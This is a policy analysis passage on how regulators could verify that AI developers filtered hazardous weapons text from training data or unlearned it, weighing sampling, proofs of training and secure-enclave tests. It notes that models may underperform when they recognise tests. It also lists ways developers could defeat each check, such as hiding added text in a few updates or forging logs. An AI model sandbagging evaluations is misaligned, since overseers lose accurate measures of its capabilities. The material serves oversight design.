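Developers will also prepare for any test they can predict. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A regulator could publish the budget and general type of attack, but keep the exact data and settings secret and change them regularly. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might perform below its ability when tested. Fine-tuning should reduce this problem, since it trains the model to answer.

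Outcome rules suit open-weight models best. Tse and colleagues recommend treating worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open release. The EU code's requirement that safeguards withstand adversarial pressure is also close to an outcome rule, but it doesn't specify how much pressure they must withstand or what counts as passing. A fair test of a closed model would attack the service through its normal interface. Fine-tuning tests would matter mainly if the company lets customers retrain the model or cannot protect the weights from theft.

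### Ways to check compliance

| Check | Access the regulator needs | What it can establish | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's documents | Reports and internal records | What the developer claims, with penalties for lying | Make false or selective statements |
| Inspecting filter code and logs | The code, classifier, logs and removed text | That a filter ran and what it removed | Add unfiltered text afterwards |
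| Sampling the corpus | The filtered text | An upper limit on how much hazardous text remains | Hand over a different corpus |
| Searching for known text | The corpus and a list of hazardous documents | Whether those documents are in it | Paraphrase or translate them |
| Testing the weights | The model, preferably with its internal probabilities | What the model readily shows | Train it to refuse or to fail the test |
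| Funded fine-tuning tests | The weights, hazardous data and computing | How much a particular attack restores | Defend only against the expected attack |
| Proofs of training data | Usually the data, code and saved copies of the model | That the declared data produced these weights | Add a little text in a few places |

Documents are the easiest evidence to collect, and regulators could get much more than developers now publish. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two, and only the gpt-oss report mentioned adversarial fine-tuning tests. Some of the other developers may have taken these measures without reporting them.

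An inspector could quickly expose a sham filter by running the classifier on labelled documents to measure its recall, then reading a few hundred of the removed documents to see whether they are about weapons or just spam. Logs can also show which stages of training the filter covered. But they record only the text that went through the filter, and a developer could have trained the model on other text as well.

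### What a million clean documents would show

Suppose an inspector draws a million documents at random from a filtered corpus and finds nothing hazardous. If a fraction p of the corpus were hazardous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1,000,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3 per million, so the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. A corpus of 400 million documents could still contain about 1,200 hazardous ones at that rate.

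The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every hazardous document. If the inspector recognises only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ s per million.

| Share the inspector recognises | Upper limit per million | Hazardous documents that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 1,200 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 1,500 |
| 50% | 6 | 2,400 |
| 20% | 15 | 6,000 |

The lower rows may be more realistic than they look. At one minute per document, reading a million documents would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so an inspector would use a classifier to pick out suspicious ones. A classifier trained on the same examples as the developer's filter would probably miss the same documents. It might catch 95% of hazardous text in general but only 20% of what the filter left behind. The regulator should therefore train its classifier on different examples, and hide some known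 hazardous documents in the sample to measure how many the inspection finds.

Sampling is much better at catching a developer who did not filter at all. If 1 document in 10,000 is hazardous before filtering, an inspector who recognizes every hazardous document needs to sample only about 30,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Inspectors can also concentrate on the riskiest text. The *Deep Ignorance* keyword list flagged about 8.4% of documents. In a corpus of 400 million, if inspectors checked a random sample of a million flagged documents and found none hazardous, they could estimate that no more than about 100 of all the flagged documents were hazardous. They would learn nothing about hazardous documents that the keywords missed, such as papers in other languages.

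Checking a larger sample would not show how many remaining documents are too many. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filters. If a few papers contain most of the dangerous detail, 1,200 remaining documents could be far too many.

#### Searching for particular documents

A regulator that knows which documents worry it most can search for them instead of sampling. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a search of all 8.3 tebibytes of the published training data for OLMo 2, an open model. The search for matching passages of at least 40 words found 156 documents that the researchers had meant to be unseen by the model. An exhaustive search can show that a particular paper is missing from the data, which random sampling can't, but it can miss shorter passages and heavily paraphrased text.

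Both checks depend on the developer handing over the corpus it actually used. To rule out a substitution, the regulator needs evidence that the finished weights were trained on that corpus.

### Testing the finished model

A regulator would struggle to tell from the weights alone whether a model had trained on a given text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) cites a careful evaluation in which most such tests did barely better than chance on large language models. Tests that seem to work often detect some other difference between the texts a model trained on and those it didn't, such as their dates.

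Testing for a whole dataset is more promising. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, compare how two models rank the words in a dataset by probability. The rankings agree more closely when neither model has trained on the dataset than when one has. For every dataset they tried, the test correctly ruled out training. A regulator would need a comparison model known not to have trained on the hazardous text. It would also need the tested model's real probabilities, which a dishonest company could falsify if the regulator could reach the model only through the company's service.

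These tests check only the training text, so to enforce an outcome rule, which concerns what the model can do, the regulator has to pay for an attack on the model or require the developer to pay. At $50 per run for a model of about 7 billion parameters, trying 20 combinations of settings three times each would cost about $3,000. The same runs might cost $300,000 for a model a hundred times larger, still a small fraction of the cost of training it. The regulator would also need a good collection of hazardous text, which could cost more than the computing but would be reusable for many models.

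For an open-weight release, the regulator can confirm that it tested the right model by comparing the files with the ones the developer published. For a closed model, it has to trust the company or use a technical method to check that the tested copy matches the one that serves customers.

### Proving which data produced the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to connect a declared corpus to the finished weights. The developer gives the verifier the data, the training code and the copies of the model that it saved during training, known as checkpoints. The verifier then has several checks available:

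1. It checks that the developer fixed the order of the data in advance. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to set both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single document would change the entire order, so the developer can't easily invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
2. It tests whether each checkpoint predicts the text the model had just trained on unusually well. Models briefly overfit to recent text, so a fake checkpoint usually lacks this pattern.
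3. It looks for sudden jumps in the weights between checkpoints, and repeats the training for suspicious or randomly chosen segments.

The new checks require as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, not counting any repeated training. They worked well in experiments with GPT-2 and a few other small models, especially at catching developers who claimed to have used text that they had left out.

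A developer evading a filtering rule would train on text it had not declared. The overfitting test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't have the hidden text to test. Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, and detected it both from a jump in the weights and by repeating the training. They acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of text added in a few segments. If 1 document in 10,000 were hazardous and the developer spread these documents evenly, they would make up 0.01% of each segment. Repeating the training might not reveal so small an addition, because hardware differences make two runs diverge slightly even when the data is the same.

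The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. And the verifier sees all of the developer's data and weights, which few companies would accept without a very secure facility.

#### Recording every training step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that is better at detecting added text. Each time the model updates its weights after a batch of text, the software records a fingerprint of the data and a compressed summary of the weights. It also repeats a random share of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest test, training took at most 19% longer.

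Checking 1% of updates caught realistic amounts of added text almost every time in tests where the text was spread evenly through training and so affected many updates. A developer could instead concentrate the text in fewer updates. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 305 million tokens, which would fill 76 updates of 4 million tokens each. If random checks were the only protection, a 1% check would have a 47% chance (0.99^76) of missing all of them. Checking 5% of updates would reduce that chance to 2% but take more work.

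The practical version also relies on the developer not being able to tamper with a disguised program on its own computers. The verifier needs access to the training data to catch a developer who falsely claims to have left out a text. It also needs to know which text to look for, so this method supplements sampling and searching but can't replace them.

#### Proofs that keep the data private

In principle, a developer could avoid handing over the data by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that every training step used the promised data, and proofs of some narrower property of the training.

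Ideally, a filtering rule would require developers to prove every training step, but such proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. Even at that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months. The proof would also show only that the developer used the promised dataset, so someone would still have to establish that the dataset contained no hazardous text.

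Liang and colleagues' method instead lets a developer prove how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses, which suits an outcome rule. The developer first locks in the weights with a cryptographic commitment. The auditor then reveals the test, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. On passages of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

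A test of weapons knowledge would still have two problems. First, the developer sees the questions, so the regulator must write new ones each time and may reveal sensitive material. Second, the score only covers the model before any attack. The developer could attack its own model by fine-tuning it and prove the result, but it would have an incentive to make the attack weak.

Researchers disagree about how soon full proofs will be practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang are optimistic in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, but note that enforcement of rules based on training compute now relies on self-reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies proof of training as still needing research and development. Casper and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs prohibitively expensive for training runs with trillions of data points.

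A law should not depend on these proofs yet, but it could require developers to register a fingerprint of the dataset before training and to keep the checkpoints and random seeds. That would cost little and let regulators investigate later if they suspected a developer had lied.

### Why unlearning is harder to verify

A developer can commit to a filtered dataset before training, and an inspector can then check it for hazardous text that should have been removed. With unlearning, the developer trains on the hazardous text and later claims to have removed its effects. The regulator has no filtered dataset to inspect, so it has to find evidence in the weights or in the developer's records.

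*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains why neither the weights nor a training log is reliable evidence. Different datasets can lead to the same weights, so nobody can tell from the weights alone that a model has unlearned something. The developer could offer a training log that leaves out the removed data, but it can forge the log. It has the model and the complete record of the original training, so it can much more easily construct a false history that ends at the same weights. Choi and colleagues' method makes this kind of forgery much harder by fixing the data order in advance, but a developer who unlearns something after training has already used the original data.

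The developer can also alter the model to pass inspection. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, considers dishonest providers who alter their logs or fine-tune the final model so that it passes. Such tampering is a particular problem for methods like RMU, which mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it.

A regulator should therefore judge unlearning almost entirely by whether the hazardous knowledge returns after fine-tuning on harmless text, and then after a deliberate attack. The fine-tuning test should come first because it is cheap and needs no sensitive data.

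### Keeping the target secret

A rule that prescribed the filtering method in detail would help attackers, but a vague one would be hard to enforce. The regulator could publish the broad categories and keep the detailed list confidential. Developers would still need some of the detail to build a filter, and the more companies receive it, the more likely it is to leak.

A classifier developed by Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) offers a partial precedent. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. After a year of testing Claude models in a secure environment, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts to test it. The NNSA checked the classifier's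 scores against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response. The process did not require Anthropic to see the most secret information or the NNSA to see users' conversations.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. This means about 73% of the prompts concerned weapons, a far higher share than in real conversations. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and, as in the sampling example, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4% even with no errors in 80 attempts. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a later step recognised as harmless after reviewing several of them together.

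The classifier screened conversations rather than training data. In a training corpus of 400 million documents, a false-alarm rate of 4% would remove about 16 million harmless ones. Synthetic prompts are also closer to a user's questions than to a technical report. To test a training filter, the agency could run the developer's classifier on real documents in a secure facility and report only the share of hazardous ones it caught. This would give the developer a trustworthy measure of recall without revealing any of the documents.

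#### Tests that neither side can read

Secrecy is also a problem for outcome rules, because regulators want to hide their questions and developers want to protect their weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a possible solution on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. They ran the model in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data while processing it so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The evaluators supplied prompts that no model had seen before, including some about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. They tested the model without getting its weights or showing Google the prompts.

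The pilot shows that such tests are feasible, but the evaluators still had to trust Google. They could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary. Google also supplied the cloud service and helped verify that the enclave was running the right software. *OVIG* (2026) cites research showing that AI workloads in trusted hardware can still be vulnerable to attack, and calls such hardware an incomplete protection. The pilot used a single chip and only asked the model questions. Fine-tuning a frontier model this way would take a large cluster of secure machines.

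Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review slowed them down more than the computing did. A regulator could reduce that delay by writing standard terms for all developers. *KNOX* (2026) describes a related design in which several regulators can verify records of a model's behaviour without seeing its weights.

### Objections to a mandate

#### Censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to make models safe are also useful to censors. One such method is pretraining filtering, which needs a lot of money and expertise but changes a model more fundamentally than other methods. Drawing on press reports, they describe how Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter out politically "problematic" text. China's internet regulator also reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000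 prompts that their models must refuse. About half of the prompts to be refused concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government can therefore censor models through rules about how companies train them or rules about how the models must behave.

One danger of filtering is that users may not notice it. A refusal shows that the model is withholding something, whereas a filtered model seems to lack the knowledge. The effect can also spread to other countries. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers to questions in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government had shaped so much of the available training text.

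The worry that a filtering law would encourage censorship is weaker for China than for democracies. Authoritarian governments already censor AI and do not need a Western biosecurity law as a model. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that governments can also ban the models they dislike. In democracies, the danger is that a list meant for weapons gradually grows. A future government might add "extremist" material, and voters would not be able to see the change because the list would be kept secret from the public to keep it from terrorists.

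Legislators could reduce this danger by naming the weapon categories in the law, so that adding one requires a public vote. They could also give an independent body access to the secret list and publish how much text each category removes. Ball and Hackemann propose standard tests for suppressed information that anyone could run without the model provider's help. An outcome rule limited to weapons tests is somewhat safer than a method rule, because the state would not choose which text a model may learn from.

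#### Loss to science

Either rule would encourage developers to remove too much, because they could be fined for leaving hazardous text in but not for taking useful text out. The regulator could also test harmless knowledge in the closest subjects, such as ordinary virology, and require the model to score within a few points of a comparable unfiltered model. Using pairs of small models, one filtered and one unfiltered, would make this comparison affordable but less reliable.

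A rule could also exempt model versions that a company serves only to vetted researchers. This would help customers of closed models more than scientists who depend on open weights, because those scientists would have to restore the knowledge themselves.

#### Models trained abroad

A national law can't control how a foreign company trains a model, and once the model's weights are public, people anywhere can download them. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A country that required filtering might therefore gain a year or less of protection while putting its own developers at a disadvantage.

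Outcome rules work better for foreign open-weight models, because a regulator can download and test these models without the developer's help but could not inspect their training data. If a model fails, the regulator can stop domestic companies from hosting or selling it.

Stronger protection would require an international agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of checks for rules on large-scale AI. An agreement on filtering would probably be among the hardest to verify, because a country could slip a few thousand documents into a training run much more easily than it could hide a huge data centre.

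#### Knowledge reached through search

Filtered models can still use documents from a search tool, so a rule has to specify whether the test allows search. If it does, and the questions are simple factual ones, filtered models will look up the answers and fail the test even if the filter worked perfectly. A test without search would not detect the danger that models can find hazardous information this way.

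The regulator could instead allow search but set longer tasks that require judgment, such as finding the errors in a protocol or choosing between conflicting papers. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their field more effectively than other people. They suggest the same may be true of models, but know of no direct test on large ones. If so, filtering would still reduce how much a model with search can help, and these tasks would measure the reduction. If filtered and unfiltered models do equally well, a regulator would have little reason to require filtering for any model that people can connect to a search tool.
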